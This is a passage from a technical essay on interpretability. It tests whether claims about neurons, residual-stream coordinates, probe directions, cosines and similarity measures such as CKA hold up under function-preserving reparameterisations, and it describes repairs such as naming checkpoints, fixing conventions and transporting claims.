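|---|---|---|
| After the intervention | (0, 1, 2) | (0, 101, 102) |
| After subtracting the average | (−1, 0, 1) | (−67.7, 33.3, 34.3) |
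| After rescaling | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | (−1.41, 0.70, 0.72) |

Setting a coordinate to zero gives the next layer different vectors depending on whether the activations have been shifted, even if the shift has no effect on the intact network. TransformerLens has an option that applies such a shift by subtracting the average from all weights that write to the residual stream. Two people who set the same coordinate of GPT-2 to zero, one with this option and one without, therefore perform different experiments, even though the intact network computes the same function in both cases.

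Replacing the coordinate with the average of all coordinates in the same vector passes the invariance test. The results are (2, 1, 2) in one case and (102, 101, 102) in the other, which again differ only by the shift. Replacing it with its own average over a dataset fails the test because the shift can vary from token to token.

With RMSNorm there is no such shift, and zero stays zero when we reorder coordinates or reverse their signs. The claim "setting coordinate 17 to zero changes the answer" passes the invariance test as long as we leave the gains as stored. If we absorb the gains and allow rotations, the claim fails, and so may any other claim about a single residual coordinate.

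### Pushing a word up or down

Claims such as "this neuron promotes the word 'Paris'" usually rest on the neuron's direct contribution to the word's logit. Each word has a vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the normalised residual vector. If we fix the last normalisation layer's divisor s at its value for the text and absorb the layer's gains into u, neuron i contributes aᵢVᵢ · u/s to that logit.

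Suppose neuron i contributes 2 to the logit of "Paris" and 1.5 to that of "Rome". Adding the same vector b to the vectors of all words changes the neuron's contribution to each logit by aᵢVᵢ · b/s. We can choose b so that this change is −3, and the neuron then contributes −1 to "Paris" and −1.5 to "Rome". The claim that the neuron raises the logit of "Paris" was true and is now false, although every probability is unchanged.

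The difference between the contributions is 0.5 in both versions, because the added term is the same for both words:

aᵢVᵢ · (u₁ + b)/s − aᵢVᵢ · (u₂ + b)/s = aᵢVᵢ · (u₁ − u₂)/s.

The claim "It favours 'Paris' over 'Rome'" therefore passes. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the vectors of the final layer and the token vectors that enter the network, so adding b to one set adds it to the other. But GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token vector, so subtracting b from every position vector keeps the input unchanged.

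If there is no natural second word, we can compare "Paris" with the average word. TransformerLens does this by subtracting the average word vector from each word's vector. According to its documentation, this makes components that only add something to every logit less likely to mislead us.

Even this meaningful claim doesn't establish that the neuron makes "Paris" more probable. Suppose a vocabulary has three words, and "Paris" and "Rome" each have a probability of almost one half. The neuron then adds 1 to the logit of "Paris", 4 to that of "Rome" and −5 to that of the third word. Its contribution to "Paris" is above the average of 0 but three less than its contribution to "Rome", so the probability of "Paris" drops to about 5%.

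### Verdicts and repairs

In the table, D is a named dataset, r is a named reference text, and a neuron's contribution is the length |aᵢ| · ‖Vᵢ‖, with the average subtracted from Vᵢ if the model uses LayerNorm. The repairs apply to the layers where the claim fails.

| Claim | Passes in | Fails in | Smallest rewording that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 17's activation is 2.3 | GELU | ReLU, gated | its absolute value is half the largest on D |
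| Neuron 17 is above zero | ReLU, GELU | gated | its gate is above zero |
| Neuron 17 is twice as active on f as on g | ReLU, GELU, gated | – | – |
| Neuron 17 is more active on f than on g | ReLU, GELU | gated | its absolute activation is larger on f |
| These are neuron 17's top 16 texts | ReLU, GELU | gated | these are the 16 texts at one end of its range |
| Neuron 17 is more active than neuron 18 | GELU | ReLU, gated | neuron 17's contribution is larger |
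| These are the ten most active neurons | GELU | ReLU, gated | these ten have the largest contributions |
| The layer's mean activation, or L1 size, is larger on a than on b | GELU | ReLU, gated | the sum of contributions is larger on a |
| 12% of neurons are above zero | ReLU, GELU | gated | 12% of gates are above zero |
| Neuron 17's kurtosis over D is 40 | ReLU, GELU, gated | – | – |
| The kurtosis over all neurons on f is 40 | GELU | ReLU, gated | the kurtosis of their contributions is 40 |
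| Deleting neuron 17 changes the answer | ReLU, GELU, gated | sigmoid | replacing it with its average over D changes the answer |
| Adding 5 to neuron 17 changes the answer | GELU | ReLU, gated | adding two standard deviations over D does; if gated, in its direction on r |
| Deleting a head changes the answer | heads without value biases | heads with value biases | replacing its output with the average over D changes the answer |
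| Setting residual coordinate 17 to zero changes the answer | RMSNorm, distinct gains as stored | LayerNorm, gains as stored | setting it to the average of all coordinates changes the answer |
| Neuron 17 raises the logit of "Paris" | models whose logits we hold fixed | models whose probabilities we hold fixed | it raises "Paris" more than "Rome" |

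## Checking claims about directions, angles and similarity

Many researchers make claims about directions instead of single units, such as "the model represents French along this direction." If the coordinates change, we can convert the direction to the new ones. But we usually also want to know the angle between two directions, or the distance between two texts, and changing the coordinates can change these numbers even when the direction itself is well defined.

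### Vectors and readouts

Subtracting a layer's average activation on English texts from its average on French texts gives a vector d of the same kind as the activations. If we replace every activation h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, d becomes Ad. Researchers call d a steering vector when they add it to activations to change what a model does.

A linear probe is a list of weights p, trained so that p · h is large on French texts and small on English ones. To give the same values in the new coordinates, p has to become A⁻ᵀp:

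(A⁻ᵀp) · (Ah) = pᵀA⁻¹Ah = p · h.

So when we stretch an axis, vectors grow along it and probes shrink. Suppose we may multiply the first coordinate by 3, as we may for a ReLU neuron. Let u and v be two difference vectors, and let p be a probe that happens to have the same numbers as u:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vector u | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Vector v | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Probe p | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
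| Readout p · u | 2 | 2 |
| Readout p · v | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine of u and v | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cosine of p and u | 1 | 0.6 |

Both readouts stay the same, but u and v are no longer perpendicular, and p and u no longer point the same way. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) would end up with a cosine of −0.8. The cosine between a probe and a vector can change in size but not in sign, because its sign is the sign of the readout.

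Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule that turns probes into vectors consistently in every coordinate system is the useless one that always gives zero. A two-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. The probe (1, 0) reads the first coordinate, so it stays the same if we double the second coordinate or add the first coordinate to the second. The vector (a, b) that the rule assigns to this probe must then stay the same too. Adding changes the vector to (a, b + a), so a = 0, and doubling changes it to (a, 2b), so b = 0.

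To convert a probe's weights into a direction that can be added to an activation, we need an inner product, a rule uᵀMv that combines two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is the case where M is the identity. Anyone who adds a probe's weights directly to an activation has chosen the dot product, usually without saying so.

Only some interventions need an inner product. Yao and colleagues discuss a study in which Arditi and colleagues controlled whether a model refuses requests, both by adding a single difference vector to activations and by removing its direction from them by projection. Adding u is the same intervention in every coordinate system, because u changes along with the activations, but the result of removing its direction can depend on the coordinates. In the example, v has no component along u before the stretch, so the removal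 leaves it at (1, −1). After the stretch, we subtract 0.8 × (3, 1) from (3, −1) and get (0.6, −1.8), which is (0.2, −1.8) in the old coordinates. Rotations preserve projections, so this isn't a problem in the residual stream, but it would be in a ReLU layer.

### Sorting claims by what they survive

Because the admissible transformations differ from place to place in a network, it helps to know the largest group of transformations that each kind of claim survives. The following table adapts the classification by Yao and colleagues:

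| Largest group | Claims that survive it |
|---|---|
| Every invertible linear map | some linear probe separates French from German texts; the activations span 22 dimensions; one subspace contains another; one difference vector is twice another |
| Rotations, reflections and one common rescaling | two directions have a cosine of 0.8; these are the leading principal components; text f lies closer to g than to h |
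| Rotations and reflections | this activation has length 40; these texts are 5 apart; adding a vector of length 5 changes the answer |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. If the standard deviation is 2 along one axis and 3 along another, doubling the values along the first makes them 4 and 3, and the leading component switches from the second axis to the first.

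Applying an invertible map to the activations never changes whether some probe can separate two languages, but it may change the accuracy of the probe that training finds. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes. Stretching an axis reduces the weight needed to read it, so the penalty favours different probes in different coordinates.

A single step that depends on the coordinates can make a whole analysis depend on them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of coordinates in two representations that correlate best, and these correlations stay the same under every invertible linear map. A popular version called SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance. The choice of directions depends on the coordinates, and the later CCA step can't remove that dependence.

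Yao and colleagues also examine KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting some of the stored keys of an attention head according to the cosines between them. Even with rotary encoding, we can stretch the planes of a key separately, so two versions of a model that compute the same function can delete different tokens. As a replacement they propose the distance

d(k₁, k₂)² = average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q.

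This is the mean squared change in attention score when one key replaces the other. Queries act as readouts of keys, so the stretch cancels. KeyDiff may still work well in practice; the objection is to explaining its success by the angles between keys.

### An inner product from the vocabulary

The distance between keys passes because its inner product changes with the coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product of this kind for words. In their notation, the probability of word y after text x is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is the word's vector. For any invertible A and any vector β, the replacements

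γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x)

leave every probability unchanged. The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it cannot single out the dot product.

This argument holds only the model's function fixed, and no ordinary transformer could produce every A⁻ᵀλ(x). But in a model with RMSNorm and a separate output matrix, the dot product of the stored word vectors can change even if we also hold the form of the layers fixed. We can rotate the residual stream by G and change the last normalisation layer's gains from D to D′, which turns each word vector γ into D′⁻¹GDγ. Every inner product becomes the dot product after a suitable rotation and stretch, so by choosing G and D′ we can make any inner product of the old word vectors the dot product of the new ones.

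Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The concepts English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable. Park and colleagues add the principle that causally separable concepts should have perpendicular directions, and they call an inner product causal if it satisfies this principle.

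To compute one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, separable concepts are uncorrelated, so learning that the word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. This still leaves one free number per dimension, and they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Setting them all to 1 gives

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the vocabulary.

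In a made-up vocabulary of four words, king is at (0, 0), queen at (1, 1), roi at (1, −1) and reine at (2, 0). The step from king to queen is the earlier vector u = (1, 1), and the step from king to roi is v = (1, −1). Stretching the first axis by 3 raises their cosine to 0.8, but it also raises the vocabulary's variance along that axis from 0.5 to 4.5, while the other variance stays at 0.5. The causal inner product of the stretched vectors, (3, 1) and (3, −1), is therefore 9/4.5 − 1/0.5 = 0, the same as before the stretch. In general, Cov(γ) becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, so A cancels. Using the causal inner product is like measuring a dose in standard deviations, with the vocabulary as the dataset.

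The formula also converts readouts into steering vectors. The difference γ(queen) − γ(king) is a readout of λ(x), since its dot product with λ(x) is the logarithm of the probability of "queen" divided by the probability of "king". Multiplying such a difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a vector we can add to λ(x). Park and colleagues did this with the average male-to-female direction in LLaMA-2, on the text "Long live the". As they added larger multiples of the vector, "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

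They then estimated directions for 27 concepts, such as male-to-female and singular-to-plural. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a reply by Golechha and colleagues, found the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it should be absent. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular (in 4,096 dimensions their cosines are typically around 0.016), and dividing by the covariance can also produce orthogonality. A better test would be whether separable concepts are closer to perpendicular than random or inseparable ones.

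In LLaMA-2, the dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, which surprised Park and colleagues. In Gemma-2B it did not capture the concepts, while the causal inner product still worked. From the invariance test, we would expect the dot product to do better in Gemma than in LLaMA-2. Gemma uses one matrix for both input and output, so we can't stretch its word vectors without changing what enters the network. Cosines between those vectors are therefore meaningful, but they are still a poor guide to concepts. Cosines between LLaMA-2's word vectors depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which happened to work for these concepts, perhaps because of how training started.

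Later papers have adopted the causal inner product despite the open questions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on it, and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to measure how separable languages are inside a model. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that the original method needs pairs of single-token words, which a concept like truthfulness doesn't have. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". The 2023 paper doesn't cover the activations of intermediate layers, which most interpretability research studies.

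### Cosines after training on dot products

Recommender systems have the same freedom in a simpler form. They learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Engineers often use the cosine between two item vectors to measure the items' similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that this can give arbitrary results. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, we can multiply any coordinate of the item vectors by a nonzero constant and divide the same coordinate of the user vectors by it. This changes the cosines without changing the predictions or the penalty. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling makes every item perpendicular to every other, so that each item is similar only to itself.

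They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and three reasonable rescalings of one trained model gave very different patterns of similarity.

If training instead penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, as weight decay does, stretching generally increases the penalty, so the cosines become unique. This uniqueness depends on holding the training objective fixed as well as the function. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. They suggest training on cosines from the start, or comparing the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

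In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the algebra but attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching an axis gives some vectors the wrong length, except in special arrangements, so the axes can no longer be stretched arbitrarily. CLIP, an image-and-text model, is trained this way. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretch has already changed their directions.

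In one illustration, Bouhsine stretches both vectors in a dot product by the same matrix and mistakenly describes the product as unchanged. For example, (1, 1) · (1, 1) is 2, but multiplying both vectors' first coordinates by 2 and their second coordinates by 0.5 gives 4.25. The product stays the same only if we stretch one vector and shrink the other by the same factors, as with activations and probes. Bouhsine's main argument doesn't depend on this illustration.

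### Comparing two networks

The coordinates of two different networks have no built-in correspondence. Early similarity measures based on CCA were therefore designed to be unchanged by any invertible linear map of either network's activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this invariance is too broad.

If we record a layer with p units on n inputs, and p is at least n, the n activation vectors are usually linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible linear map can turn any n independent vectors into any other n independent vectors. With three texts and three units, for example, it can turn independent activation vectors into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps therefore gives the same score to every such representation,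 whether the network is trained or random. With 4,096 units, 2,000 texts would not be enough for such a measure to tell any two networks apart.

More data would solve this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues had another reason not to ignore stretching, which applies for any number of inputs. Stretching an axis changes how a network learns, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance. A rotation doesn't change the distribution of training runs if the random initial weights favour no direction. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to agree in their largest principal components, and a measure that ignores stretching can't detect this agreement. They therefore wanted a measure that ignores only rotations, reflections and a common rescaling.

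Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), begins by computing the dot product between every pair of inputs, separately in each network. It then compares the two tables of dot products. Let X and Y contain the activations of the two networks, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Linear CKA is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It keeps the relative distances and angles among the inputs and discards the axes.

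Let X be the four word vectors above, and let Y be the same vectors with the first axis tripled. After centring, the diagonal entries are 2 and 2 for XᵀX, 18 and 2 for YᵀY, and 6 and 2 for YᵀX, and all other entries are zero. CKA is therefore 40/(√8 · √328) ≈ 0.78, while CCA is 1. If X and Y were the activations of two ReLU neurons, they could come from networks that compute the same function, so the claim "these layers have a CKA of 0.78" would fail the invariance test. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the same claim would pass.

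Later work has not settled on a measure. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) again treats invariance under linear maps as the most natural requirement, because a model's function determines its representations at best up to such maps. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) connects the two positions by noting that a measure's invariances implicitly determine the family of predictors for which it compares representations. Ignoring stretching makes sense if we want to know what linear probes with weights of any size could read, but not if large weights are penalized.

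*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear CKA close to 1 implies a good fit by rotation and by linear regression, but a good fit by regression doesn't imply a high CKA. A low CKA may therefore mean only that one network's activations are a stretched version of the other's.

The looser standard works well for some questions. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested whether similarity up to linear maps can show that two models use the same algorithm. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, turned each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each transformer. Their score is 1 when similarity can't distinguish the variants of two programs. It averaged 0.43 among the four programs based on sorting, and 0.01 between those four and the two based on counting.

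An invariant measure can still give an unreliable answer if we choose the inputs badly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that raw scores can be biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions, so they need calibration. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Pre-trained models scored an average of 0.0545 higher than simple spectral features on how well they matched this arrangement. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, changed this gap by 0.146 on average. Every similarity measure takes the set of inputs as given, so no choice of invariances can remove this effect.

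### When an angle is safe

A claim that stays true only under rotations, reflections and a common rescaling is safest in the residual stream. Normalisation layers divide by the ordinary length of the residual vector, so the architecture supplies an inner product there. Because of the skip connection, any rotation must be the same at every layer, so even the cosine between a vector from layer 10 and one from layer 20 passes the invariance test. A cosine between vectors from two separate models fails it, because we can rotate each model independently.

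With LayerNorm, we have to remove the arbitrary shift before comparing directions. The residual vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) have a cosine of 0.79. Adding 100 to every coordinate of both vectors raises it to 0.9999 without affecting the network. If we subtract each vector's own average, we get (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), whose cosine is −0.5 regardless of the shift.

Absorbing the normalisation gains doesn't change the residual vectors, but it does change the weights that read them. Suppose two neurons have stored input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the gains on the two inputs are 3 and 1. The stored weights are perpendicular, but with the gains absorbed they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. The cosine to report is 0.8, because it depends only on the products of gains and weights. Tripling a gain and dividing all the weights behind it by 3 leaves those products unchanged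 but can change the stored cosine.

The same step gives word vectors a second invariant inner product. If we multiply the word vectors by the last layer's gains, the cosines between their differences stay the same under every transformation that the architecture allows. The causal inner product is invariant under more transformations but depends on the vocabulary, and the two inner products may give different results.

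An angle that fails the invariance test may still be a fact about one trained set of weights. Yao and colleagues accept such claims but require evidence that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs before anyone generalises from it.

| Vectors we want to compare | What to do before taking a cosine |
|---|---|
| Residual vectors, RMSNorm | nothing |
| Residual vectors, LayerNorm | subtract each vector's average coordinate |
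| Input weights of neurons | multiply by the gains; with LayerNorm, then subtract the average |
| Word vectors | take differences between words, then treat them like input weights |
| Activations of a GELU layer | nothing |
| Activations of a ReLU or gated layer | multiply each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector, with the average subtracted for LayerNorm |
| Queries or keys | compare the attention scores they produce instead |
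| Values | leave out the value biases and apply the head's output matrix, then treat the results like residual vectors |

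## Auditing and repairing claims that name a coordinate

Most of the repairs so far replace a claim that fails the invariance test with a slightly different claim that passes. The mathematical psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov makes this look almost too easy. He argues that we can reword any unambiguous statement that fails the test so that it passes, by writing out the constants whose values depend on the choice of scale.

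Take the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's, which is true of 110 and 100 °F but false in centigrade. Let z be the reading of a thermometer at zero degrees Fahrenheit, and write the claim as

(today − z) / (yesterday − z) = 1.10.

On the Fahrenheit scale z is 0, and the ratio is 110/100 = 1.10. On the Celsius scale z is −17.8, and the ratio is (43.3 + 17.8)/(37.8 + 17.8) = 61.1/55.6, which is also 1.10. Similarly, the Stefan–Boltzmann law holds for Celsius temperatures if we raise t + 273.15 to the fourth power instead of t. The invariance test cannot distinguish the constant 273.15, which marks absolute zero, from 17.8, which marks nothing of interest. Dzhafarov places no substantive restriction on which constants we may write out.

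The trick also works on neurons. "Neuron 17 is more active than neuron 18" fails the invariance test in a ReLU layer, because rescaling can change activations of 3 and 2 to 3 and 4. We can repair the claim by giving each neuron a unit uᵢ that equals 1 in one checkpoint (one stored set of weights) and is rescaled by the same factor as the neuron's activations. After the rescaling, a₁₇/u₁₇ is 3/1 and a₁₈/u₁₈ is 4/2, so neuron 17 is still more active relative to its unit. The reworded claim is "in this checkpoint, neuron 17 is more active than neuron 18". Writing "coordinate 17 of this checkpoint" repairs an index in the same way.

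A claim that fails the test lacks a reference, as "three taller than Boris" lacks a unit, but it isn't nonsense. Narens and Mausfeld (1992) similarly describe meaningless quantitative relationships as those whose definition depends on particular conventions of measurement.

But the reworded claim is about one checkpoint, and we can't yet conclude anything about others from it. Dzhafarov also leaves only one use for the test, deciding whether a statement follows from a given list of laws. If it does, the constants already in those laws are enough to make it invariant. Physicists use this in dimensional analysis. For example, a formula that needs the speed of light to balance its units cannot follow from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation alone, because the speed of light appears in neither. Similarly, premises about a network's function and the form of its layers don't pick out coordinate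 17, so no conclusion about coordinate 17 follows from them unless something else identifies it.

### Name the checkpoint and its processing

The easiest repair is to state which weights the claim is about. Sweeney cites a study by Dai and colleagues that traced the association between Ireland and Dublin to neuron 2141 of layer 9 and neuron 1122 of layer 10 in the language model BERT. Anyone with the same weights can look up these two neurons, but the indices would be useless in a BERT retrained from scratch.

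Naming the model is often not enough to identify a coordinate, because software may change the weights as it loads them. Version 3 of TransformerLens keeps the weights as Hugging Face distributes them. By default, the older loader absorbed LayerNorm's gains and centred the weights, and a compatibility switch in version 3 restores this behaviour. The same residual coordinate of GPT-2 can therefore have different values in the two loaders.

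Compression changes coordinates too. QuaRot rotates the residual stream, and Karasan notes that SpinQuant does as well. After such a rotation, coordinate 17 is generally a mixture of many old coordinates. *Same Function, Different Gradients* gives the further example of methods that shift scale between adjacent layers to make the weights easier to store at low precision. Compression pipelines routinely follow such a step with gradient-based pruning, so the gradients used for pruning are computed in whatever coordinates the earlier step produced.

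In his study of normalisation gains, Sweeney published the revision identifier of each checkpoint and a SHA-256 digest of each list of gains, so that readers can tell exactly which weights he inspected. A digest is a short string computed from the data, and in practice it changes if any stored number changes.

### Fix a convention

A convention picks one version of the network out of all those that compute the same function. In a ReLU layer, for example, we can multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its output vector Vᵢ and divide Vᵢ by that length, so that all output vectors have length 1. (With LayerNorm, we first subtract the mean of each Vᵢ's entries from that vector.) This procedure gives the same activations however the neurons were rescaled. Unlike naming a checkpoint, it lets two people with differently rescaled copies compare their numbers without knowing how either copy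 was rescaled.

Gated neurons also need a rule for the sign. Reversing the linear input weights Uᵢ and the output vector Vᵢ, but not the gate weights Gᵢ, reverses the sign of Gᵢ · Uᵢ, so we can choose the version in which this dot product is positive. The rule is fragile when Gᵢ and Uᵢ are nearly perpendicular, because a little further training may reverse the sign. Sorting the neurons by their average contribution on a dataset would also fix their indices, but further training may swap neurons whose averages are close.

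The balancing of paired weight matrices in *Same Function, Different Gradients* is also a convention. For a product BA, it replaces B by cB and A by A/c, where

c = √(‖A‖ / ‖B‖).

If A and B have sizes 8 and 2, then c = 2 and both end up with size 4. If somebody had already rescaled them to 16 and 1, then c = 4 and the result is the same. With this convention, the three attention heads with the largest gradients were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. Balancing the eight public checkpoints in the study required factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so their stored weights were already nearly balanced.

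Different scaling conventions can rank the same two neurons differently. Suppose neuron 17 has activation 3 and input and output weights of length 1, while neuron 18 has activation 2, input weights of length 0.5 and output weights of length 1. With unit-length output weights, the activations are 3 and 2, so neuron 17's is larger. If we instead rescale the input weights to unit length, neuron 18's activation doubles to 4 and becomes the larger one. Both comparisons are meaningful once we name the convention, but we need a reason to prefer one of them. Unit-length output weights are the better choice for a reader who wants to know what the neurons add to the residual stream.

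The choice of convention may also affect training, even if it doesn't affect the function the network computes. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) uses an extra term during training to keep a small network near a fixed convention. ("Gauge fixing" is the physicists' phrase for choosing a convention.) Random rescalings changed the network's outputs by at most about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error, yet training with the extra term stayed stable at learning rates where ordinary training became unstable. The task was a toy regression with one input, so the result provides little evidence about large models.

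### Transport the claim

The third repair, called transport, is to record the change of coordinates and rewrite the claim to match. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 in one copy of a model becomes coordinate 203 with its sign flipped in another copy. "Raising coordinate 17 makes the model refuse" must then become "lowering coordinate 203 makes the model refuse". The rewrite has to change both the index and the direction, because the old index refers to the wrong coordinate and raising coordinate 203 would push it the wrong way.

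We can transport a steering vector through any invertible matrix by applying the same matrix to it. For a map that only reorders residual coordinates and flips some signs, Sweeney works out what happens to each kind of object:

| Object | How to transport it |
|---|---|
| Steering vector or linear probe | reorder the entries and flip signs |
| List of important coordinates | replace each index; keep the sign if the list says which way to push |
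| Change to weights that read from the residual stream | reorder the columns and flip signs |
| Change to weights that write to it | reorder the rows and flip signs |
| RMSNorm gains | reorder only |
| Adam's running average of squared gradients | reorder and flip nothing, since squaring removes signs |

Unlike the other repairs, transport keeps the object itself usable. A convention lets us compare two copies of a model, but somebody who has trained an add-on for one copy usually wants to run it on the other. Transport makes this possible only if someone has kept the map between the copies.

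### Auditing a pipeline that reports indices

Sweeney also turns these ideas into an audit for any method whose output is a list of coordinates:

1. Run the method on the original network and save the list.
2. Apply a random exact reparameterisation to the weights and record it.
3. Run both networks on the same inputs and confirm that their outputs agree up to rounding error.
4. Run the method on the new network and compare the two lists as they stand.
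5. Use the recorded map to translate the new list back, and compare again.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* describes an independent audit of the same form, which is valid only if the outputs match. If they differ, we can no longer attribute a change in the list to the coordinates. The paper then adds a step, repeating the comparison with a proposed remedy under the same reparameterisation.

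The reparameterisation has to act on the coordinates that the indices refer to. Relabelling the residual stream doesn't change any neuron's activation, so it cannot test a list of neurons. For the BERT study, Sweeney therefore reordered the neurons.

One audit ranked residual coordinates by their value times their gradient and listed the top ten. It then reordered the coordinates and flipped signs, which changed the logits by at most 0.00002 across four language models. None of the 10 indices agreed with the original list until they were mapped through the reordering, and then all 10 did. The sign flips don't affect the ranking because they cancel in the product.

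We could have predicted both numbers without running the models. Two random lists of ten out of 4,096 coordinates share 0.02 indices on average, so we should expect 0 of 10 after a random reordering, and algebra guarantees 10 of 10 after mapping. The audit is useful because it checks a real pipeline, including any undocumented steps. If a step has a hidden dependence on the coordinates, as the shuffling in Karasan's case did, the lists will still differ after mapping. If the method includes random steps, we also need to rerun it without reparameterisation to see how much its output varies between runs.

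Sweeney transported steering vectors for sentiment, flattery and refusal in TinyLlama. Their effects on the model's preferences changed by less than 0.00003 on average, but the ten largest entries before and after transport had at most 0.05 indices in common on average. A paper that published the full vector would therefore let readers transport it and get nearly the same effect, which they could not do with only its top ten indices.

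### Moving an adapter to a relabelled copy

Errors in transport can destroy a trained object. A LoRA adapter is a small update, written as a product of two thin matrices, that adapts a model's weights to one task. Sweeney trained adapters to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. He then relabelled the underlying model with a random signed permutation and moved the adapter to the relabelled copy in three ways. The numbers are accuracies:

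| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled, adapter transported with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled, adapter reordered without signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Relabelled, adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |

The difference between 0.945 and 0.944 is one sentence out of 872. Reordering without signs made the adapter useless on Qwen, and a short calculation shows why. Let ΔW be the adapter's change to weights that read from the residual stream. A column with the wrong sign is off by twice its size, so its squared error is four times its squared size. Half of the columns have the wrong sign on average, so the expected squared error is 2‖ΔW‖². Leaving the adapter out gives a squared error of only ‖ΔW‖², so by this measure, reordering without signs is worse than having no adapter.

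When the signs are random, copying the adapter unchanged has the same expected squared error as reordering it. This may be why neither wrong method is consistently better. Copying did better on Qwen, and reordering did better on TinyLlama.

If nobody kept the map, we can sometimes recover it. We run both copies on the same text, correlate every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the largest total absolute correlation. We use absolute values because a coordinate whose sign was flipped has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so maximizing signed correlation would rule out the correct match. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, matching by absolute correlation recovered all of the reordering, while matching by signed correlation recovered about half. On TinyLlama, 22 tokens of text were enough.

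These recoveries worked because an exact map existed, but recovery can become unreliable after further training. Sweeney relabelled the starting model of nine fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained each for 1,500 steps. Directly matching the final checkpoints of two runs recovered 60.3% of the correspondence on average, while chaining together matches between checkpoints saved every two steps recovered 91.1%. But in one run of Llama-3.2-1B, two of the chain's 750 links misplaced 1,901 and 2,017 of the 2,048 coordinates, and the full chain matched only 0.29% of the coordinates correctly. Keeping the map recorded at the start took no effort, and it scored 100% by construction because the benchmark used it as the correct answer.

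### Claims carried to a further-trained model

Companies release many models as a base version and several descendants, such as versions trained further on mathematics or on following instructions. These versions compute different functions, so an exact map between them need not exist. Sweeney matched their residual coordinates by absolute correlation and counted how often a coordinate's best match had the same index.

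Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematical descendant, 96.2% of coordinates kept their index. All coordinates did so between base models and their instruction-tuned versions in three other families or sizes. This pattern can identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its actual parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at every index, the closest sibling at 91.5% of indices, and a model of the previous generation at 0.2%.

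The few exceptions are mostly noise. In the mathematical model, the fit reversed the signs of 29 coordinates, but none of these reversals appeared with the same partner in all four collections of text that Sweeney tried. When a model descends from the one in the original claim, we should therefore keep the old index rather than fit a new map.

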